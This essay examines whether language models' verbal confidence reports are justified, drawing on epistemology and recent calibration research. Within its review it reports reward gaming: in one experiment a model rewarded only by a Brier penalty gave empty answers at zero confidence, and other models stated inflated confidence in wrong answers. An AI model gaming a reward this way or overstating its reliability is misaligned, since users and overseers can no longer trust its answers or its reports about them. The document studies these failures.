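Miao and Ungar also report that the relation between confidence and accuracy reverses when a model has to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, an effect they call "reasoning contamination". In Qwen, the cosine between the two directions was as high as +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it did both. But their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they say they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.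 The change must come from the instruction to do both tasks, or from what the model computes in response to it. It doesn't show that working through a problem spoils a model's judgment of its own answer.

We can separate a model's confidence in an answer from its confidence about a kind of question by changing the answer while keeping the question fixed. If a model rates "Oslo" and "Helsinki" equally highly as answers to the same question, its rating reflects only the question. Kumaran and colleagues ran a related test on Gemma, replacing the activations for the answer with averages from other trials. Gemma's high ratings fell to the lowest level, so they depended on the answer. But averaged activations are not the same as a wrong answer, and a model might give a low rating to anything it can't make sense of. According to Miao and Ungar, a 2026 paper by Seo and colleagues identifies "answer-independence"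 as a cause of overconfidence, which points the other way. Both findings could be right if models take their answers into account, but not enough.

### Comparing a model with other models

A model's confidence report may depend on its answer and still use only information that anyone could get from reading the question and answer. One way to test this is to show both to a second model and ask how likely the answer is to be right. If the second model predicts the first model's successes as well as the first model does, the first model's reports need not rely on information available only to that model, and could be based on how hard the question is and how plausible the answer looks.

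If the first model does better, it may have access to its own states. But it may instead have more information about sport, or the second model may have too little information about the first one's record to judge it fairly. A good comparison would therefore use a second model that has as much information about the subject and has been given many of the first model's marked answers.

Neither result would settle whether the justification is immediate. Two people who look at the same tree can each have immediate justification for believing that it is there, so immediate justification doesn't require private evidence. And a friend who has kept a record of Norman's clairvoyant beliefs might predict Norman's successes better than Norman can, but that wouldn't mean Norman's own beliefs depend on the record. The comparison could still undermine one foundationalist account, on which the model's confidence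 in "Oslo" is like a person's awareness of her own headache, because we wouldn't need that account if outsiders did equally well.

### Introspection and injected states

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments on introspection that use concept injection. Researchers add the pattern of activity associated with a concept to a model's activations, then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. Nothing in the conversation mentions the concept, so the model can't infer the right answer from the text or from general knowledge about language models. This is an advantage over asking about confidence, where the model can always base its report on the question and answer.

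Kumaran and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that models have some introspective awareness, and say their own results are consistent with this. They leave open whether the process they found is introspection in any stronger sense. Their steering experiment resembles concept injection, since they also added a pattern to the model's activations and looked for an effect on its reports. But Gemma only had to give a rating, without having to recognise that it was in an unusual state or that the state was one of confidence.

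The difference matters to a foundationalist like Fumerton, who requires conscious awareness. A change in the rating shows only that the state has an effect. Naming an injected concept comes closer to what he requires, but a state the model isn't aware of could cause that too. A reliabilist doesn't need the model to name the concept.

Success at naming an injected concept would also be weak evidence about confidence reports, since a person can be good at noticing a headache and bad at judging how sure she is of an answer. Even an accurate report of the model's own confidence would support the claim about the speaker, not the claim about Oslo.

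### Why a causal link is not enough

The steering experiments show that an internal state can cause a confidence report without justifying it. When Miao and Ungar steered Mistral towards high confidence on maths problems, its average stated confidence rose from 64.7% to 99.0%. When they steered it towards low confidence, the average fell to 23.1%. In these runs the model rated its chances without solving the problems, so the steering gave it no new information and made it no better at maths. Its reports therefore can't all have been justified, even though each had an internal cause.

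The steering pattern came from prompts that told the model to be more confident or more cautious, so it might represent something like "give a high number" rather than confidence in any particular claim. It could still explain the model's reports, just as an internal state explains what a person says when she exaggerates her confidence at a job interview.

Miao and Ungar then made the reports more accurate by steering the stated confidence on each question towards the probe's estimate of the model's success rate. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on maths problems fell from 14.9 percentage points to 3.7 in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral, and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. (These are reductions by factors of about 4, 11 and 3, although the paper describes them as 4 to 7.) The steered confidence is causally linked to a signal that correlates with accuracy, and its size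 fits that signal.

A reliabilist might count the steered reports as justified, if the probe and the steering belong to the process that produces them. But the researchers built that process with an answer key, and someone who sides with Norman's critics will say that the researchers have the justification and the model does not. If an unsteered model contains a good estimate of its own accuracy, and that estimate counts as evidence the model has, it may have propositional justification for a lower confidence than it states. It would lack doxastic justification for the lower confidence, because it doesn't hold that credence, and for the stated one, because its evidence doesn't support it.

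Defenders of strong theory-dependence can appeal to the same result, because an internal estimate of how often the model succeeds on such questions looks like the background information they think every report needs. But if Miao and Ungar are right, the models make little use of this estimate in their reports, so the reports would not be based on it.

We could learn more by giving a model its record, as the user did in the example with easy and hard questions. If the model's report doesn't change despite this defeater, the report is unjustified from then on. If the report does change, that shows only weak theory-dependence.

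A more direct test would remove a model's estimate of its own accuracy and check whether the signal still affects the number the model states. If it did, the signal's effect would not depend on that estimate, and the foundationalist's account of the report would be more plausible. If it did not, the foundationalist's opponent would have better evidence than any experiment so far has provided. Even then, the model might need the estimate to make a report at all without the estimate being part of what supports the report, like the vocal cords in Alston's example of a spoken request.

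## Making reports calibrated, and whether calibration carries over to new tasks

Miao and Ungar made models' confidence reports more accurate by altering activations while the models ran. Researchers more often train a model, either by rewarding it for stating accurate probabilities or by teaching it to choose words that match an internal signal. They can also leave the model unchanged and adjust the numbers it reports, using data on how often it has been right.

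These methods can all work well on familiar questions, but how they perform when the subject, the difficulty or the model changes matters more to the dispute about foundations. If a report stays calibrated after such a change without new information about accuracy, the signal behind it seems to depend little on a background theory. If someone has to measure the model's success rate again to restore calibration, the reported confidence depended on that rate.

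### Why ordinary training encourages guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues blame models' overconfidence partly on the way people grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with only a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model scores best by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined work this way.

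"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and scoring a correct answer 1 point, "I don't know" 0 points, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its formula yields 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right would then gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. One that is 70% likely to be right would lose 0.2 points on average, so it should say "I don't know".

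Kalai and colleagues also argue that models are fairly well calibrated after the first stage of training. In this stage, a model learns to predict text, and training penalizes it less when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after this stage but less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. This suggests that later training can make calibration worse, though the evidence concerns token probabilities rather than the confidence numbers a model states.

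### Rewarding an accurate number

A penalty for wrong answers trains a model only to judge whether its confidence is above the threshold. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) also score the confidence the model states. A model that states confidence *q* earns 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is one point for being right, minus the Brier penalty.

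Suppose that "Oslo" has a 0.8 chance of being right.

1. The expected reward is 0.8 × (1 − (1 − q)²) − 0.2 × q², which simplifies to 1.6q − q².
2. This is highest when q is 0.8, where it comes to 0.64. Saying "100%" would earn 0.60 on average, and saying "50%" would earn 0.55.
3. In general, an answer with a probability *p* of being right earns 2pq − q². The best report is q = p, which earns p².
4. Since p² increases with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If "Helsinki" has a 0.1 chance, it can earn at most 0.01.

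The point for being right is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that accurately reports 80% confidence in "Oslo" loses 0.16 on average, while a model that gives a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence loses nothing. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with the penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but never right.

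The method requires an answer key for the training questions. It also assumes that something in the model differs between right and wrong answers, because the reward can't create information the model doesn't have.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They deleted some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack information it needed. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. This average, called expected calibration error, was 0.37 for a model rewarded only for right answers and 0.03 for one trained with the new reward, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%).

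They then tested both models on six sets of questions not used in training. The accuracy figures below are for the model with the new reward.

| Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error, new reward | Calibration error, right-or-wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (used in training) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
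| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.88 |

Calibration carried over to TriviaQA almost completely. But the model's accuracy there was similar to its accuracy in training, and its calibration error was larger on datasets that were much easier or much harder. On CommonsenseQA it must have been mostly underconfident, because it was wrong only 9% of the time, which left little room for overconfidence. By the same reasoning, it was mostly overconfident on SimpleQA.

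A program that always reported 62%, the success rate in training, would have had an average error of 0.24 on the six new sets, compared with 0.21 for the trained model. The trained model was much better than that program at telling right answers from wrong ones, since on TriviaQA it gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one 73% of the time. This resembles the earlier example of a signal that is equally informative on easy and hard questions but warrants different confidence levels. The success rate doesn't fully explain the error, however, because a version trained on maths problems had a calibration error of only 0.10 on GPQA, even though it was right 73% of the time on maths and 43% on GPQA.

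On CommonsenseQA, the model rewarded only for right answers looks better calibrated than the other model. It reports 85% to 100% confidence whatever the question, and on this dataset it happened to be right 91% of the time. Damani and colleagues call this match between confidence and accuracy spurious. It arises in the same way as the good calibration of the program that prints "80% sure" after every answer.

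Before stating its confidence, the model trained with the new reward writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with its answer. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the new subjects. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on a written argument, though the model could still be relying on other information it treats as true.

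Its reports were also less coherent on new subjects. When it gave several incompatible answers to the same HotpotQA question, its confidence in them added up to about 1, as it should. On the new subjects, the total tended to be more than 1.

### A score at the end or a warning on the way

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where *p* is the stated confidence. This is Damani and colleagues' formula with the brackets multiplied out, and the results were similar. On factual questions, calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

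The model didn't achieve this by reporting its average success rate every time, which would have given it a Brier score of 0.23 rather than 0.17. Guo and colleagues also examined the activations from which the model produces the number. Before training, these indicated a high number for right and wrong answers alike. Afterwards, they indicated lower numbers for many of the wrong answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a structure the model already had. If so, the model mainly learned to translate an existing signal into a number. A reliabilist can accept that a number learned in this way is justified, provided the translation stays accurate.

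A second experiment trained the model to insert a marker in its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without it and earned 0 with it. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, and we ignore an extra penalty for repeating the marker, its expected score is 3.5*p* with the marker and 7*p* − 2 without it, so it should use the marker when *p* is below about 0.57. The marker therefore conveys less than a number does, but it appears before the model has settled on an answer, when looking something up can still help.

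Across six sets of factual questions, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, and the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Guo and colleagues also built a system that uses the marker and a probe on the model's activations to decide when to look for evidence. The system looked for evidence on 576 of the 653 questions the model got wrong, compared with 128 of 848 before training.

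Both experiments used several question sets, and confident errors fell on all of them. They fell least on Natural Questions, which consists of questions people typed into a search engine. The marker training also worked on a Qwen model, which flagged nearly the same share of its errors. But the researchers had to train that model separately, so only the method carried over between models.

### Why a model needs examples of low confidence

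A good training signal is not enough if the examples are badly chosen. Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how consistently it could answer a question. For each of 2,000 trivia questions, he set the target confidence by how many of the model's ten attempts were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Following his preregistered plan, he trained the model only on the 1,107 questions for which its most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it errors.

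This made the model's reports worse. The chance that a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy on new trivia questions fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Removing the questions it got wrong had removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, so the model could do well in training by saying "95%" every time.

Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. The chance that it ranked a right answer above a wrong one rose to 0.774, but its accuracy fell again, to 49.7%. As a control, he shuffled the confidence levels among the questions, and the model then ranked its answers no better than chance. So the model trained on the unshuffled levels had learned something about its answers, not just how to format a report.

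But the retrained model was not well calibrated. It almost always reported either 5% or 95% confidence, and it was right 22.3% of the time when it reported 5% and 77.1% of the time when it reported 95%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, its ability to rank answers improved only from 0.535 to 0.616. Its accuracy there rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, perhaps because the training had changed how it phrased its answers, which makes the before-and-after comparison hard to interpret. Cacioli treats all the retraining results as exploratory.

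Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar problem with reinforcement learning. They tested three models that write out their reasoning, and these models stated confidence below 50% less than 5% of the time, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model produces. Wang and colleagues prove that the pressure to change how often a model states a number is proportional to how often the model already states it, so rare numbers stay rare for a long time.

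They confirmed this by training Qwen3-8B on maths problems with Damani and colleagues' reward. The model's calibration error fell, but it got no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. When they moved from one set of maths problems to a harder one, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

They solve this by adding a training stage before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the researchers set the confidence for each answer halfway between the success rate for that question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The average is still 60% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3), so the model learns both how hard the question is and which answers to trust. The researchers also use equal numbers of examples at every level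 of confidence.

When reinforcement learning followed the extra stage, calibration error on maths fell to 0.09, compared with 0.14 without that stage. On general questions, which were not part of the training, the error was 0.18 instead of 0.31, still about twice the error on maths. The method also worked on a second model, Gemma4-E2B, which again needed its own training.

### Faithful reports and calibrated reports

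The methods so far use an answer key to match a model's reports to the facts. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) instead match the reports to the model's own uncertainty, without checking whether its answers are right. They drew ten answers from the model to each of 5,654 questions about fairly obscure people and works, and measured its confidence in an answer by how many of the other answers did not contradict it. They then rewrote each answer to include a phrase expressing that confidence, such as "possible" for 40% to 55% or "very likely" for 80% to 90%, and trained the model on the rewritten answers.

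Reports can be faithful but badly calibrated, or calibrated but unfaithful. Suppose a model answers 100 familiar questions. On 50 it is steady, giving the same answer in nine runs out of ten, and it gets 45 right. On the other 50 it is divided, giving the same answer in only five runs out of ten, and it gets 25 right. It then answers 100 harder questions and is again steady on half and divided on the rest, but it gets only 30 of the steady ones and 10 of the divided ones right.

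| What the model reports | Faithful to its consistency? | Calibrated on familiar questions? | Calibrated on harder questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "90%" when steady, "50%" when divided | yes | yes | no |
| "70%" every time | no | yes | no |
| "60%" when steady, "20%" when divided | no | no | yes |

The first model accurately reports how consistent its answers are, which makes it overconfident on the harder questions. The second is calibrated on the familiar questions only because 70 of its 100 answers are right. To produce the third set of reports, someone would have to know how often steady answers and divided answers are each right on the harder kind of question.

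In Eikema and colleagues' experiments, faithfulness carried over well to new questions. Training raised the faithfulness score of OLMo2, a 13-billion-parameter model, from 0.52, barely above the 0.5 for unrelated reports, to 0.78 on questions like those in training. On two other sets of general-knowledge questions, the trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77, although its accuracy ranged from 22% on the first set to 66% on the last. Nothing had to be re-estimated, because the method doesn't use how often answers are right. Eikema and colleagues caution that the new questions differ in style and difficulty but are not entirely outside the original domain.

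A faithful report supports the claim about Oslo only if consistent answers tend to be right, and models sometimes repeat their mistakes. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two recent models a set of trivia questions, then asked each question three more times (*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*). One model got nine questions wrong at first and repeated the same wrong answer all three times on four of them. The other got eight wrong and repeated its answer all three times on two. Going by those attempts, a faithful report would have called all six wrong answers certain.

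Even so, low consistency can indicate that questions are hard. On the obscure questions, where only 22% of its answers were right, OLMo2 described more than half of its answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". This strange wording shows that the model often disagreed with itself on a subject it knew little about. A signal that weakens as questions get harder needs less correction than one that stays the same.

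### Correcting the number afterwards

Another method treats the stated number as evidence about the answer, in the way that a doctor might use a thermometer known to read two degrees too high. Researchers collect reports, mark the answers right or wrong, and fit a rule that converts each report into a better number. One standard rule, Platt scaling, works with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that an answer is right:

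new log-odds = a × (stated log-odds) + b.

The slope *a* makes reports more or less extreme, and *b* moves them all up or down. The rule can apply to a report from any source, but it assumes that higher stated confidence goes with a higher chance of being right and that new questions resemble the marked ones.

The earlier example of easy and hard questions shows what *b* does. The odds of a right answer before considering the signal fell from 7:3 to 3:7, so we multiply the odds in every report by 9/49. This turns a report of 90% into 63% and one of 37% into 10%, the right figures for the hard questions. In the formula, *a* stays at 1 and *b* becomes the logarithm of 9/49, about −1.7, so only the base rate needs to be estimated again.

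Cacioli's retrained model needs the opposite correction. When it reported 5% and 95%, it should have reported about 22% and 77%, which requires a slope of about 0.42 and hardly any shift. Its average confidence was roughly right, but it exaggerated the difference between its good and bad answers.

This kind of correction can't help a model that gives every answer the same number, but most reports seem to contain usable information. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted the rule to 22 combinations of model and task and found a positive slope every time, meaning that higher confidence went with a better chance of being right, although the numbers themselves were often wrong. A correction may not need much data either. According to *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), 50 marked answers are enough to substantially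 improve the calibration of confidence based on token probabilities in maths.

The same paper found that corrections carry over unevenly between sets of questions and between models, so a correction that works when moved from A to B may fail from B to A. *BaseCal* (2026) reports that a simpler rule, temperature scaling, also fails when accuracy differs between sets of questions. It adjusts only the slope, so it leaves a report of 50% at 50% however hard the questions become.

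*BaseCal* also describes a method that carries over better. It recovers confidence from signals in the base model, the version before the later stages of training, and needs questions but no answer key. Across several sets of questions, it remained useful when the success rate changed. This fits Kalai and colleagues' claim that base models start out well calibrated. It is also one of the better cases for foundationalism, because the method didn't need data on how often the model was right. However, the questions were all factual, and the base model may already register how difficult they are.

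Changing the wording of the request can also require a new correction, fitted to new data. Meyer and colleagues first asked each model for an answer and a confidence level together, and later asked how likely the same answer was to be true. DeepSeek Flash answered 91% of the questions correctly, but when asked later, it gave its answers an average probability of only 78%. Asking again in different words, with the answers unchanged, moved between 4% and 9% of the reports across an 80% threshold.

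They also tried averaging each model's stated confidence with the agreement among its repeated answers. This slightly improved DeepSeek's Brier score, from 0.042 to 0.040, and worsened Claude Sonnet 5's from 0.049 to 0.069. Neither change was statistically reliable, and nothing suggested that one formula would suit both models.

A model can also make the correction itself. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) gives the model its record on the most similar problems it has faced, including the confidence it stated and whether it was right, and tells it to trust this record over its gut. If the model does so and its new number is justified, the justification is inferential. Norman the clairvoyant could have made the same kind of inference if his friend had shown him the list of his past successes. But the model still needs a first number to correct, and the record doesn't show what supports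 that number.

### How far good calibration travels

Several other methods also improve calibration on subjects outside the training data. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) trained some models on maths and others on code, then tested each group on the other subject without further adaptation. Its models remained better calibrated than those trained by rival methods. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on maths to state their confidence before and after reasoning, which improved calibration on trivia and graduate-level science. On new subjects, when the answer was right, confidence also rose by about five percentage points on average after reasoning, so the reports were responding to something other than the topic. But the paper says calibration on unfamiliar questions "remains challenging".

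Probes have transferred less well to new tasks. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a confidence signal read from a model's activations carried over between similar sets of questions, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and maths. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports much the same. These failures may be due to the probes, since a probe trained on one subject can come to rely on features that matter only there. Still, they count against the idea that researchers have found a single state of confidence that they can read the same way on every subject.

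Most of the evidence about other models shows that a method works again when each new model is trained with it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), for example, improved calibration in a Llama and a Qwen model, but trained each one separately. Such evidence shows that many models have a signal that training can use, but not that the same signal warrants the same reported confidence in all of them. A reliabilist should not be surprised if the warranted confidence differs, because reliability belongs to a particular process, and one model's process may be more reliable than another's.

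When calibration survives a change of difficulty, the model may be estimating the difficulty itself. After Wang and colleagues' extra stage of training, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy across the sets of maths problems rose from 0.77 to 0.96, and on the general questions it rose from 0.51 to 0.73. Nobody told the model how hard the new sets were, but it had learned from examples that included the success rate for each question. A defender of strong theory-dependence can therefore say that it had acquired background information about what kinds of questions it finds hard. A foundationalist can reply that a signal may vary with difficulty, as the look of a distant tree varies with the fog, without being a belief about difficulty.

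A strong enough signal would make this question matter less to the reported confidence. If the high signal in the example of easy and hard questions were 99 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, instead of four times, it would warrant 99.6% confidence on the easy questions and 97.7% on the hard ones. The reports that Meyer and colleagues collected suggest that some recent models have quite strong signals. Without special training or correction by the researchers, the two models gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one about 95% of the time, and their calibration errors were only 0.03 and 0.05.

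Those figures come from 99 trivia questions, and the models answered more than 90% of them correctly. Three or four of each model's apparent errors were marking mistakes, which would have made well-founded confidence look like overconfidence. When Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek for claims about people's lives, only five of the claims they could check were false, but its average confidence in those five was 83%.
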